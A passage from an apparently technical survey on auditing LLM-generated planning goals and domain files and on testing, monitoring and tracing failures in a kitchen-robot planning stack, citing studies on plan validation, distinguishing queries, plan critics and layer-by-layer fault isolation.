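Several tools are meant to make formulas easier to judge. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has the language model explain which part of the request each part of the formula expresses, and discusses software that draws a formula as a timeline. The timeline may be the safer aid because software computes it from the formula itself, whereas a model that has misunderstood an operator can repeat the mistake in its explanation. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502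 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which formalises dangerous driving situations, describes a tool that generates example signals for a formula. The researchers, who have a background in logic, found that it helped them notice where their drafts differed from what they meant. They were reporting their experience, not an experiment, but it fits Hurley and colleagues' suggestion that software should find the awkward cases and show them to people.

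### Comparing a file with a reference

If a correct file already exists, a program can compare the generated file with it. Planetarium's equivalence algorithm does this for problem files. *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models* (Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu) does it for about 100 domain files, using nine language models and three ways of generating a file. The models could correct each file up to three times after seeing a parser's error messages.

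For the two methods that build a file action by action, corrections raised the share of files that parse from 61–65% to about 93%. The score for matching the reference preconditions reached only 64 out of 100, and the score for effects was 70. Both are $F_1$ scores, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of what the model wrote is in the reference) and recall (how much of the reference the model wrote). Tantakoun and colleagues think preconditions are harder because descriptions usually state what an action does and leave its requirements implicit.

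Files that need syntax corrections are also more likely to have the wrong content, even after they parse. The averages apparently count files that don't parse as zero. If we adjust for this and assume that the corrections didn't change files that already parsed, files that parsed at the first attempt scored about 75 on preconditions, and files that parsed only after correction scored about 55.

Comparing a file with a reference can detect any kind of difference between them, but not what the reference itself leaves out. A new kitchen usually has no reference, so the method is more useful for choosing a language model than for checking the file the model has just written.

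### Plans that must pass or fail

A person who can't write a reference file may still be able to say that one plan should work and another should not. A program can run both plans through the domain file, report any that gives the wrong result, and search for a repair to the file. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher tested language models on their 12 damaged domains and compared them with a symbolic program that searches for such repairs. After the repair, each good plan must run and reach the goal, and each bad plan must fail at a specified action.

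The symbolic program looks for the smallest set of edits that satisfies every test, without using the meaning of the names. The language models either saw the domain file alone or saw the tests as well. The $F_1$ score here compares the proposed edits with those that would restore the original file. These are the strongest results:

| Repair method | $F_1$ | Tests passed | Tests passed on Thoughtful |
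| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symbolic program | .49 | all | all |
| GLM 5.2, domain file only | .87 | .82 | .06 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, domain file and tests | .82 | .92 | .06 |

Language models are quickly getting better at repairing these files. With default settings and without the tests in the prompt, the best model from 2025 scored .53 and the best from 2026 scored .85. A repaired file still isn't guaranteed to pass, and on Thoughtful, a solitaire card game, nearly every test failed. When the tests are in the prompt, Thoughtful accounts for almost the whole shortfall. DeepSeek averaged .92, so it must have passed more than 99% of the tests on the other eleven domains.

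The symbolic program's result is probably more important for an auditor. The program passed every test but found only 41% of the edits that would restore the original domains. A file can therefore satisfy all its example plans and still be wrong in many places the examples don't cover. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher recommend letting a language model rank the plausible edits while a symbolic program enforces the tests, but they have not built this yet.

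Example plans can also reveal that the vocabulary is too small. Suppose that, before anyone added `broken` to the kitchen domain, a person supplies two plans for getting the glass and the plate into the sink. The plan that moves the plate first must pass, and the plan that moves the glass first must fail at the last action, when the plate lands on the glass. In this file the glass and the plate are interchangeable, since both are items and both start on the table. Swapping their names turns one plan into the other, so any set of preconditions that allows the first plan also allows the second. The symbolic program would therefore find no repair within the vocabulary, and the engineer would know to add a predicate, such as `heavy`, instead of adjusting the preconditions again. But the person had to know about the danger to write the second plan.

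### Deleting and altering conditions

A program can find some faults by deliberately changing the specification. Verification engineers call a condition *vacuous* if it does not affect whether the system satisfies the specification. The usual example is a rule of the form "if A happens, then do B" in a model where A never happens.

Suppose the person adds `(not (broken glass))` to the goal, and the vocabulary has `broken`, but no action lists it as an effect. A vacuity check replaces the condition with its opposite, `(broken glass)`, and runs the planner. The planner finds no plan, because no action in this domain can break a glass, so the original condition excludes nothing. This is an easy way to detect one of the faults that Klassen, McIlraith and Muise describe, in which the model wrongly makes a side effect impossible. But the check can't show whether the model is wrong, because the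 same result would be harmless if all the dishes were plastic.

*Mutation* comes from software testing, where a program makes small changes to the code and checks whether any test now fails. Mutating a goal measures how well the example plans catch errors in it. Suppose the goal is to have the glass and the plate in the sink, and the only example is a plan that carries both there and must pass. If the program deletes the condition about the plate, the example still passes, so it would not reveal that a language model had left out the plate. The set also needs a plan that moves the glass to the sink but leaves the plate on the table, and that must fail.

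Both techniques start from the written conditions and are good at finding any that have no effect or that no example tests. Missing conditions are harder to find, because the program has to guess what to add.

### Letting the user choose between outcomes

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could generate cases in which two candidate specifications differ. A person could then judge a concrete outcome without having to read a formula.

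Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, work this out for temporal logic on finite runs. Their program keeps a list of all formulas, up to a certain size, that agree with the user's answers so far. It then repeats four steps:

1. It takes its current best formula and a rival from the list.
2. It looks for a run that satisfies only one of them. If there is none, the two formulas mean the same, and it drops the rival without asking anything.
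3. Otherwise it asks the user whether the run is acceptable.
4. It deletes every formula that disagrees with the answer.

In their example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them. The user wants a delivery after every pickup, with no second pickup in between. At one point the program's best formula requires only that a delivery follows every pickup. The program shows the user the run "pickup, pickup, deliver", and the user rejects it, which rules out that formula. The program reached the right formula after 16 labelled runs with the help of one hint in ordinary language, compared with 20 runs without the hint.

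The program found all 36 target formulas when it compared every candidate formula, of which there were at most 5.1 million. After ten initial labelled runs, it needed an average of 6.2 more when any sequence of events could occur, and 2.5 more when it showed only runs that were possible in a given environment.

The simulated user in these experiments labelled every run correctly. A single wrong label deletes the right formula. If a real user is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all 16 labels are right in only 44% of sessions. The guarantee also requires the right formula to be on the list, which contains only formulas over the propositions the designer supplied.

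Changing the form of the question can reduce mistakes. In *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), 18 computer science students answered queries from tools that write small programs. Some queries asked for the correct output for a given input, and others offered a few described options. On two image tasks, accuracy was 52% and 60% higher with the options. Siu and colleagues independently recommend having people choose between specifications instead of approving one, because a choice doesn't favor "yes". Nobody seems to have tested this on planning goals yet, but it is the most promising remedy for the bias Siu and colleagues found.

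In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) have the robot ask about individual changes instead of whole runs. The robot reverses PDDL's default by changing only the features the user has explicitly permitted. It asks about a few of the others, chosen to keep its worst possible loss low. The kitchen robot might ask "May things end up on the floor?" and "May things end up in the sink?" These questions are easy to answer, but like the other queries, they can only cover features in the model.

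### A trained judge of plans

A person can't answer questions about every plan, so one alternative is to train a model to compare plans with the request. *Aligning LLM+PDDL Symbolic Plans with Human Objective Specifications through Evolutionary Algorithm Guidance* (Burns, Hughes and Sycara, 2024) describes PlanCritic, a system that handles requests such as "make sure the scout asset only visits the endpoint once" in a simulated effort to clear a waterway. GPT-4 translates the request into a formal constraint. The system then makes 20 altered versions of the constraint, has a planner produce a plan for each, and keeps the versions whose plans a neural network rates as fitting the request. It repeats this until the network rates a plan as fully fitting the request, for at most three rounds.

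The network was right 75% of the time on validation data. The whole system produced a correct plan for 47.65% of 277 requests, compared with 32.49% for GPT-4's translations alone. That gain combines two opposite effects:

| GPT-4's translation | Correct plan after the search | Wrong plan after the search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct (90 requests) | 56 | 34 |
| Wrong (187 requests) | 76 | 111 |

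The search repaired 41% of the wrong translations and broke 38% of the correct ones. Results also varied widely with the type of request. Correct plans rose from 16 to 30 out of 30 for "the scout reaches the endpoint before the debris vessel moves", but fell from 28 to 3 for "all assets are at the ship dock at the end".

Searching many plans tends to find a judge's errors, just as it finds errors in a domain model. For requests to remove all underwater debris, Burns and colleagues report that the judge had a false-positive rate of 100%, so searching longer for an approved plan would not have helped. In a second domain, satellites, only 6% of the initial translations were correct, so the search had few correct translations to lose, and it raised the figure to 34%.

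A judge that has both the request and the plan can detect a wrong goal without a reference file or a person. Using its verdict to decide when to ask the user would be safer than using it as a target for search. The critic in Laule and colleagues' PDDLCoder is a more recent language model and did much better, but it too evaluates only the plan's predicted course.

### An audit of "clear the table"

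Take the original request again, with the formal goal that nothing is on the table and a shortest plan that pushes the glass and the plate off it. The automatic checks give these results:

| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Parser, planner and plan validator | All accept the goal. |
| Comparison with a reference | Impossible, since nobody has written one for this kitchen. |
| Vacuity check | No warning. If the goal exempts the glass, the plan leaves it on the table, so the condition matters. |
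| Adding "and nothing is on the floor" | The plan changes from two pushes to carrying both items to the sink. |

A program can find the useful contrast in the last row without understanding glass or floors. It lists the predicates that the plan makes true and the goal leaves out, forbids each in turn, and plans again. Here the only such predicate is `on-floor`. The program then shows the person two outcomes, dishes on the floor and dishes in the sink, and asks which they meant. The person can choose the sink without reading a formula or imagining a malicious robot, and the program then adds the condition.

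It then repeats the procedure on the new plan, which makes `in-sink` true. If the goal also forbids the sink, no plan exists, because the hand can hold only one item. The audit then ends because it has no further contrast to show.

The same procedure can find unwanted conditions in a goal. Suppose there is also a vase of flowers on the table, and the goal includes removing it. Deleting that condition gives a plan that leaves the vase there, and a person who likes the flowers where they are will choose that plan.

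Two kitchens can have exactly the same files, including the corrected goal, even if the detector for `in-sink` works in one but also accepts a glass balanced on the rim in the other. Every check in this audit uses only the files, so it must give the same result for both kitchens, however good the checker is and whether it is a theorem prover, an expert or a future language model. To tell the kitchens apart, somebody has to put a glass on the rim and see what the detector reports.

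## Testing the controller and tracing a failure to its layer

Putting a glass on the rim tests one detector in one situation. An engineer can test a skill similarly, by choosing a starting state, running the skill and comparing the result with the domain file. Deciding which states to try is the hard part.

Even a small domain allows many possible descriptions of what the robot does. An action's preconditions can require a fact, forbid it or ignore it, and its effects can make the fact true, make it false or leave it alone. Two of these nine combinations are redundant (requiring a fact and then making it true, or forbidding it and then making it false), which leaves seven for each pair of an action and a fact. Two actions and five facts make ten pairs, so there are $7^{10}$, or about 280 million, possible descriptions.

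### Queries that separate two descriptions

Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019), in *Asking the Right Questions*, find the right description without listing them all. A query consists of a starting state and a short plan. The robot runs the plan in a simulator, and the answer is the number of steps it completed and the state it reached. The algorithm settles one entry at a time:

1. It picks a fact and a place for it, such as `wet` in the preconditions of `pick-up`, and forms three candidates: the action requires the fact, forbids it or ignores it.
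2. For two of the candidates, an ordinary planner searches for a starting state and a plan on which their predictions differ.
3. The robot runs that plan.
4. The algorithm discards any candidate that the answer refutes and moves on to the next entry.

Rejecting a candidate early saves the most work because it also eliminates the three more detailed descriptions built on it at the next stage, the nine at the stage after that, and so on.

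Suppose the kitchen's domain file says only that `pick-up` needs an item on the table and an empty hand. The simulator can start with a wet glass or a dry one:

| Candidate for `pick-up` | Prediction for a wet glass | Prediction for a dry glass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requires `wet` | Works | Fails |
| Forbids `wet` | Fails | Works |
| Ignores `wet` | Works | Works |

The robot tries the wet glass and completes zero steps. This contradicts two candidates, but the algorithm doesn't discard them yet, because the attempt may have failed due to another precondition that no candidate includes so far. It looks for a similar state in which the action works, then changes the facts that differ one at a time. Here the robot succeeds when the glass is dry and everything else is unchanged, so `pick-up` must forbid `wet`. The engineer has found a precondition missing from the domain file.

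Verma and colleagues prove that the algorithm always ends with descriptions that behave exactly like the robot. The proof assumes that each action always has the same result in the same state, and that simple lists of preconditions and effects over the user's predicates can express the robot's behaviour. The user also has to define every predicate as a function of the simulator's state. These are the measured costs for four of the ten standard planning domains they tested:

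| Domain | Actions | Predicates, counted once for each way to fill in their arguments | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gripper | 3 | 5 | 17 |
| Logistics | 6 | 18 | 68 |
| Rovers | 9 | 82 | 370 |
| Freecell | 10 | 100 | 535 |

The method also worked on two simulated games whose states were given as images, using 201 queries for Sokoban and 252 for a game with doors. The researchers wrote an image classifier for each predicate and left noisy classifiers to future work.

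Running hundreds of queries is practical in a simulator. On a real robot, 370 queries at two minutes each, including resetting the scene, would take about 12 hours, and some would break a glass. But if the simulator doesn't model slippery glass, `pick-up` works on wet glasses there, and the faulty domain file passes the test.

### Skills that work only some of the time

A trained grasp may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) extends the method to such skills. Each query is now a policy instead of a fixed plan, and the robot runs it several times. The algorithm first learns which outcomes are possible, then estimates their probabilities from how often each one occurs. In the paper's café robot example, `pick-item` ends with the robot holding the item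 70% of the time, drains the battery 20% of the time and changes nothing 10% of the time. To reach the accuracy at which an earlier learner levelled off, the method needed at most 4% as many samples.

The experiments ran each query policy five times, which is too few to find rare damage. If a grasp breaks one glass in a hundred, five attempts have a 5% chance of showing it, and an engineer needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance. The guarantee also depends on the vocabulary. If the user's predicates don't include all those needed to describe the robot's behaviour, the learned description will be correct but may be incomplete. For example, it can't include a cracked glass if the vocabulary has no `broken` predicate, however many queries the engineer runs.

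These experiments tested planning systems and simulated games with known rules, not neural networks that turn camera images into motor commands. A network's behaviour can depend on details that no predicate represents, such as which way a handle points. If the grasp fails whenever the handle points away, the learned description might list a 70% success rate for `pick-up`. That rate would be correct on average over the states tested, but it would hide a condition the engineer could have added.

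The robot can also change after the test. Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022), in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, give the example of a rover that could collect rock samples with a half-charged battery until an update made it require a full one. Recordings of successful runs can show a new ability but not a lost one, because the rover never collects a sample on half a battery. Their method therefore also compares plan lengths. If the old description allows a shorter route between two states than the one the rover now takes, the rover has probably lost an ability, and the algorithm directs its queries at the actions where the two routes diverge.

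When half the entries in the description had changed, this took 61 queries on Rovers instead of 316 for a fresh assessment of the same accuracy. The saving has a price, because a change that leaves no trace in the recordings escapes the queries too. Detecting lost abilities also requires the robot to take the shortest plan it can, which a controller trained by imitation has no particular reason to do. (All three methods take the names of the robot's actions as given. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) tries to discover what a system can do without such a list.)

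### Monitoring a plan while it runs

Even a thoroughly tested skill will sometimes fail in use. Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, argued that a robot must check its own progress if its software can't fully model its surroundings. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, described a program that did this for the Stanford Research Institute's robot. It carried out only the parts of a plan that the task still needed and could repeat parts. In the fuller system of Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), STRIPS made the plan and a program called PLANEX supervised its execution. The system could also generalise a finished plan and reuse it as a single step in a later one.

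To skip and repeat steps correctly, a monitor needs to know which facts the rest of the plan depends on. Working backwards from the goal gives this list for the plan that puts the plate in the sink before the glass:

| Steps still to run | Facts that must hold now |
| --- | --- |
| None | Plate in sink, glass in sink |
| Put glass in sink | Plate in sink, glass in hand |
| Pick up glass, put it in sink | Plate in sink, glass on table, hand empty |
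| Put plate in sink, then both glass steps | Plate in hand, glass on table |
| All four | Plate on table, glass on table, hand empty |

After each action, the monitor looks for the shortest remainder whose facts all hold. If the glass slips out of the robot's hand and lands upright on the table, the third row matches and the robot picks the glass up again. If a person has already put the glass in the sink, the first row matches and the robot stops. If the glass is on the floor, no row matches, and the planner has to make a new plan or report that none exists.

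### Why a monitor needs a separate sensor

This procedure starts from facts that someone has to supply. In *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, Wilkins (1984) explicitly assumes that new information reaches the monitor as predicates, which avoids the difficult problem of producing them from sensor data.

If the monitor gets its facts from the planner's own labelling function $L$, it can't detect that function's errors. Suppose $L$ gives the same labels to a glass on the rim, $s_{\text{rim}}$, and a glass in the basin, $s_{\text{basin}}$. Whatever rule $m$ the monitor applies to those labels,

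$$L(s_{\text{rim}}) = L(s_{\text{basin}}) \;\Rightarrow\; m(L(s_{\text{rim}})) = m(L(s_{\text{basin}})).$$

The plan predicts `(in-sink glass)`, the detector reports `(in-sink glass)`, and the monitor records a success. A better monitoring rule would not help, because the monitor never receives the information needed to distinguish a success from a failure that produces the same predicate.

A second sensor helps if it fails in different situations from the first. Suppose the camera accepts 10% of misplaced glasses, nearly all on the rim. A scale under the whole sink also registers the weight of a glass on the rim, so adding it removes almost none of these errors. A light beam across the floor of the basin works better, because a glass on the rim doesn't interrupt it. If the beam wrongly accepts 5% of misplaced glasses and its errors are independent of the camera's, the two sensors together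 accept only 0.5%. Each sensor's average accuracy wouldn't reveal this difference, so an engineer should test the pair on the same awkward placements.

When the sensors disagree, the monitor can detect that one of them is wrong but can't identify which. The robot can then look again from another angle or ask a person. This causes needless interruptions when the beam misses a glass that is properly in the basin.

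### Simulating a plan before it runs

A monitor detects a bad step only after the robot has taken it. In *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data*, Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues (2026) check the whole plan before the robot acts. They had a simulated robot arm make 160,000 random pick-and-place moves with blocks, then trained two networks on the data. One compresses each scene into symbols that a classical planner can use. The other predicts how far each block will move, with an average error of 2.0 cm.

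The planner proposes several plans, because the same action can have different outcomes in states that share the same symbols. The second network simulates each plan step by step, starting with the one the planner found most often. A plan passes if the network predicts that the blocks will end within 7 cm of the goal. If no plan passes, the system falls back on a slower search that uses the second network directly. In one case, the network correctly predicted that the most likely plan would leave a block out of line, and the next plan passed and worked.

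Of the plans that passed the check, 94.2% succeeded when the robot ran them, and of the plans that failed the check, 90.9% also failed when run. Without the check, plans from the symbolic level succeeded 72% of the time on problems made with one random action and 29% of the time on problems made with five.

Monitoring is still needed even with the check. On the five-action problems, the full system succeeded 60% of the time, and 72% when it could observe the scene and replan. Prediction errors build up over a long plan, and a fresh observation removes them.

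The test measures only the distance to the goal it was given, so a plan for the wrong goal passes as easily as one for the right goal. Both networks also learned from the same random moves. Dogangun and colleagues point out that random exploration rarely produces some of the critical changes that long plans need, so the symbols and the check may be unreliable in the same places. When the two networks disagree, however, either the action description or the motion prediction is wrong, and running that one action will usually show which.

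### What a success rate leaves out

To trace a failure, an engineer needs to know how the plan failed, not just that it did. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 tasks in ordinary language, ten of them impossible. Each task has a PDDL model that is hidden from the language model. A validator uses the PDDL model to check whether each action is applicable, whether the plan reaches the goal and whether any plan exists.

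In the offline test, a language model writes the whole plan at once. In the online test, it acts through tools that inspect or change the state, and an inapplicable action ends the attempt. The best configuration solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks offline and 40% online. The online test is no harder in principle, because an agent can read the task in four calls, then write and carry out the same plan it would have written offline. Every successful offline plan would have fitted within the call limit. The lower online score must therefore come from how the agents work rather than from the environment.

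The validated traces separate failures that a success rate lumps together:

| Configuration | Every action applicable | Task solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o offline, reasoning step by step | 80.0% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite offline, answering directly | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o online, alternating reasoning and tool calls | 52.5% | 40.0% |

In the first row, nearly every failure involves an inapplicable action, so blocking such actions and asking for another would address most of them. In the second row, 20% of the plans follow all the rules but don't reach the goal. A validator that checked only preconditions would have accepted those plans.

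Inapplicable actions ended about two thirds of the online attempts at solvable tasks. The agents could have checked the state before each action, but they did so for only 7.3% of their actions. The offline planners did better without checking at all, so Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues note that infrequent checking can't fully explain the failures. They suspect that the online agents commit to single actions before they have a complete plan.

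One agent design added a critic, a second call to the same language model to review each action before it took effect. The critic received the same history as the agent and couldn't inspect the state. Inapplicable actions ended 66% of attempts with the critic and 67% without it. This resembles the monitor that shares the planner's labels, except that here the information existed but the critic couldn't access it.

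The systems also rarely recognised when a task was impossible, doing so in only 32 of 360 attempts. A benchmark of only solvable tasks would have missed this failure. The systems wrongly gave up on a solvable task once in 1,440 attempts.

The 78% and 40% come from old models. The study used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and their smaller versions because the prompting methods it tested were designed for models without built-in reasoning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave newer models the PDDL files of 360 difficult problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the best classical planner's 234, while GPT-4.1 solved 20. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini still solved 231. Those models planned without acting, so the results don't show whether the gap between planning and acting has closed too.

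### Replacing one layer at a time

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues could trace failures because they had a correct model of every task and true facts about every state. In a real kitchen, an engineer can get some of the same information by replacing one layer with a version they trust, rerunning the same tasks and checking whether the failure goes away.

| Layer | Trusted replacement |
| --- | --- |
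| Formal goal | A goal whose outcomes the person has checked |
| Domain model | Descriptions tested against the real skills |
| Symbol grounding | True labels from a simulator or a person watching |
| Skill | A scripted movement, or a person operating the arm |
| Subgoal reward | The reward for the whole task, with the skill retrained on it |
| Execution | A person who carries out each step as the plan states it |

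Several experiments described earlier follow this pattern. Caselli and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by replacing generated subgoals with real ones, and Parac and Ardon used runs with true labels to show how much wrong labels had reduced performance.

Tests have to measure failure independently of the layers under test. If the robot's `in-sink` detector is the measure of success, replacing the detector changes the scoring as well as the robot's behaviour. A person should therefore check the sink to determine whether each run succeeded.

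Some replacements also require retraining. A wrong reward affects a skill during training, so correcting the reward afterwards doesn't change the skill. A skill trained on wrong labels may likewise keep behaving the same way when given correct ones. Parts trained together may also be adapted to each other. Grislain and colleagues found that their retrained controller did slightly worse with subgoals from human demonstrations. Swapping in a trusted layer can therefore make the robot perform worse for a while even if that layer is correct.

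Small differences in failure rate take many runs to detect. An engineer needs over 400 runs of each version to reliably detect a fall from 10% to 5% (with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level). With twenty runs on a real robot, the engineer can identify a fault that causes half the failures, but probably not one that causes a tenth.

### When two faults hide each other

Suppose the kitchen robot has a towel and a skill for drying glasses, and the domain file correctly requires a dry glass for `pick-up`. The detector reports every glass as dry. The drying skill also leaves glasses wet. In an invented test with 100 runs of each version, these are the numbers of glasses that don't reach the sink:

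| Labels | Drying skill | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot's | The robot's | 60 |
| True | The robot's | 58 |
| The robot's | Scripted | 60 |
| True | Scripted | 5 |

With true labels, the planner calls for the glass to be dried, and the robot rubs it with the towel until time runs out. With a scripted drying skill, the planner still treats the glass as dry and never uses the skill. An engineer who replaced one layer at a time would conclude that neither the labels nor the drying skill was at fault, although together they account for 55 of the 60 failures.

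Faults can also combine in the opposite way, so that fixing either one seems to remove nearly all the failures. Suppose `put-in-sink` leaves 40 glasses in 100 on the rim, and the detector accepts them all. If true labels replace the detector's output, the robot detects the misplaced glasses and tries again up to twice, which leaves about 6 failures ($0.4^3 = 6.4\%$). If a scripted skill replaces `put-in-sink`, no glass ends up on the rim. The failures therefore have no single "real" cause. Repairing one fault is enough for now, but the other will matter again if somebody changes the repaired part.

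Testing every combination of six layers would take 64 versions, but the engineer can start with 14. They test the original robot and a version with all six layers replaced by trusted ones. Then they replace one layer at a time in the original, and put one original layer at a time back into the fully trusted version. Putting layers back exposes the two drying faults, since each causes failures even when everything else works. The rim faults show up when layers are replaced, because the failure requires each of them. Faults that interact in more complicated ways may not show up in either series, and then the engineer has to test pairs of layers.

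### When no trusted version exists

An engineer often has no perfect detector or scripted version of a delicate skill to substitute, but can make the layer's task easier instead. Printed markers on the dishes help the camera tell them apart, and plastic cups with rubber grips are hard to drop. If the failures disappear once the dishes have markers, the fault was probably in object recognition.

Another option is to make a layer slightly worse on purpose. If flipping 2% of the labels doubles the failures, the plan depends heavily on labels, and the robot's existing label errors are a likely cause of its failures. This is weaker evidence than a replacement, because a system can be sensitive to errors that it doesn't currently make. For labels, a person can usually get better evidence by checking a sample of recorded images, including some from runs that the robot counted as successes.

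The only trusted version of the goal is the person's own judgement. Checking the written goal before the robot runs can reveal likely omissions. After a run, the most direct evidence of a misspecified goal is that the robot read every fact correctly and every step did what the plan predicted, but the person still objects to the result.

### Faults, signs and tests

| Fault | Observable sign | Test that isolates it |
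| --- | --- | --- |
| The formal goal omits a condition. | The run matches the plan, the labels are true, and the person rejects the result. | Replace the goal with one whose outcomes the person has checked. |
| The vocabulary lacks a predicate. | Two runs get the same correct labels, and the person accepts only one. | Add a predicate that separates them, describe which actions change it, and plan again. |
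| An action description lacks a precondition. | The skill fails in some states where the domain file allows it. | Run the skill from two states that differ in one fact. |
| An action description lacks an effect. | The step succeeds, and other facts change that the plan left alone. | Run the skill alone and compare all true labels before and after. |
| The detector gives wrong labels. | The monitor reports success, and a separate sensor or a person disagrees. | Replace the robot's labels with true ones. |
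| The system loses track of the reward machine's state. | The policy acts as if it were at a different stage of the task. | Give the policy the true machine state and leave the reward unchanged. |
| A subgoal reward is misspecified. | The skill scores well on its own reward, and a later step fails or does damage. | Retrain the skill on the reward for the whole task. |
| The controller lacks the skill. | It fails even with good subgoals and no habitual target in view. | Use a scripted movement or have a person operate the arm. |
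| The controller ignores the plan. | The robot does the same thing whatever the plan asks for. | Change only the plan and compare the actions. |
| Two faults hide each other. | No single replacement helps. | Replace every layer, then put the originals back one at a time. |
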